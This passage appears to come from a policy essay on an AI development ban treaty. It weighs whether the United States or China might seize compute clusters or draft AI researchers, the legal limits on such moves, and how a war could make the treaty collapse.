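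That route is plausible for chips, but other governments could retaliate. If the United States suddenly seized several large clusters, China might suspect it of preparing for secret training. China could respond by demanding more inspections, blocking transfers or taking over its own companies' data centers. The United States would have the same suspicions if China seized clusters first. A state that valued the treaty would therefore have good reason to rent data centers openly and declare what it was using them for.

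Lack of need would probably do more than the treaty to keep the United States from drafting AI researchers. After a severe ban, enough eligible people might volunteer to fill the jobs that American defense programs could offer. If they did not, raising pay would be simpler than a draft, which would require a new law, provoke lawsuits and bring in unwilling people. Any remaining shortage would more likely be of specialists in small chips, sensors or covert cyber operations, whom a draft of language-model researchers would not supply.

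Neither of the recent U.S. federal AI initiatives appears to have changed this. The accord technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not allow officials to take over a data center or direct an employee. The task force Trump named in October can coordinate agencies, but a president cannot give it powers over private property or labor that Congress has not given him.

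Governments are most likely to take over data centers and direct researchers during a major war, when the ban might no longer be in force. Congress might restore the draft, judges would probably defer more to the president, and China could mobilize under its existing law. But a war between the United States and China would also endanger the treaty. If the treaty collapsed, both governments would probably want their best researchers and largest clusters back on general AI, which could be worth more to them than any specialized weapon.
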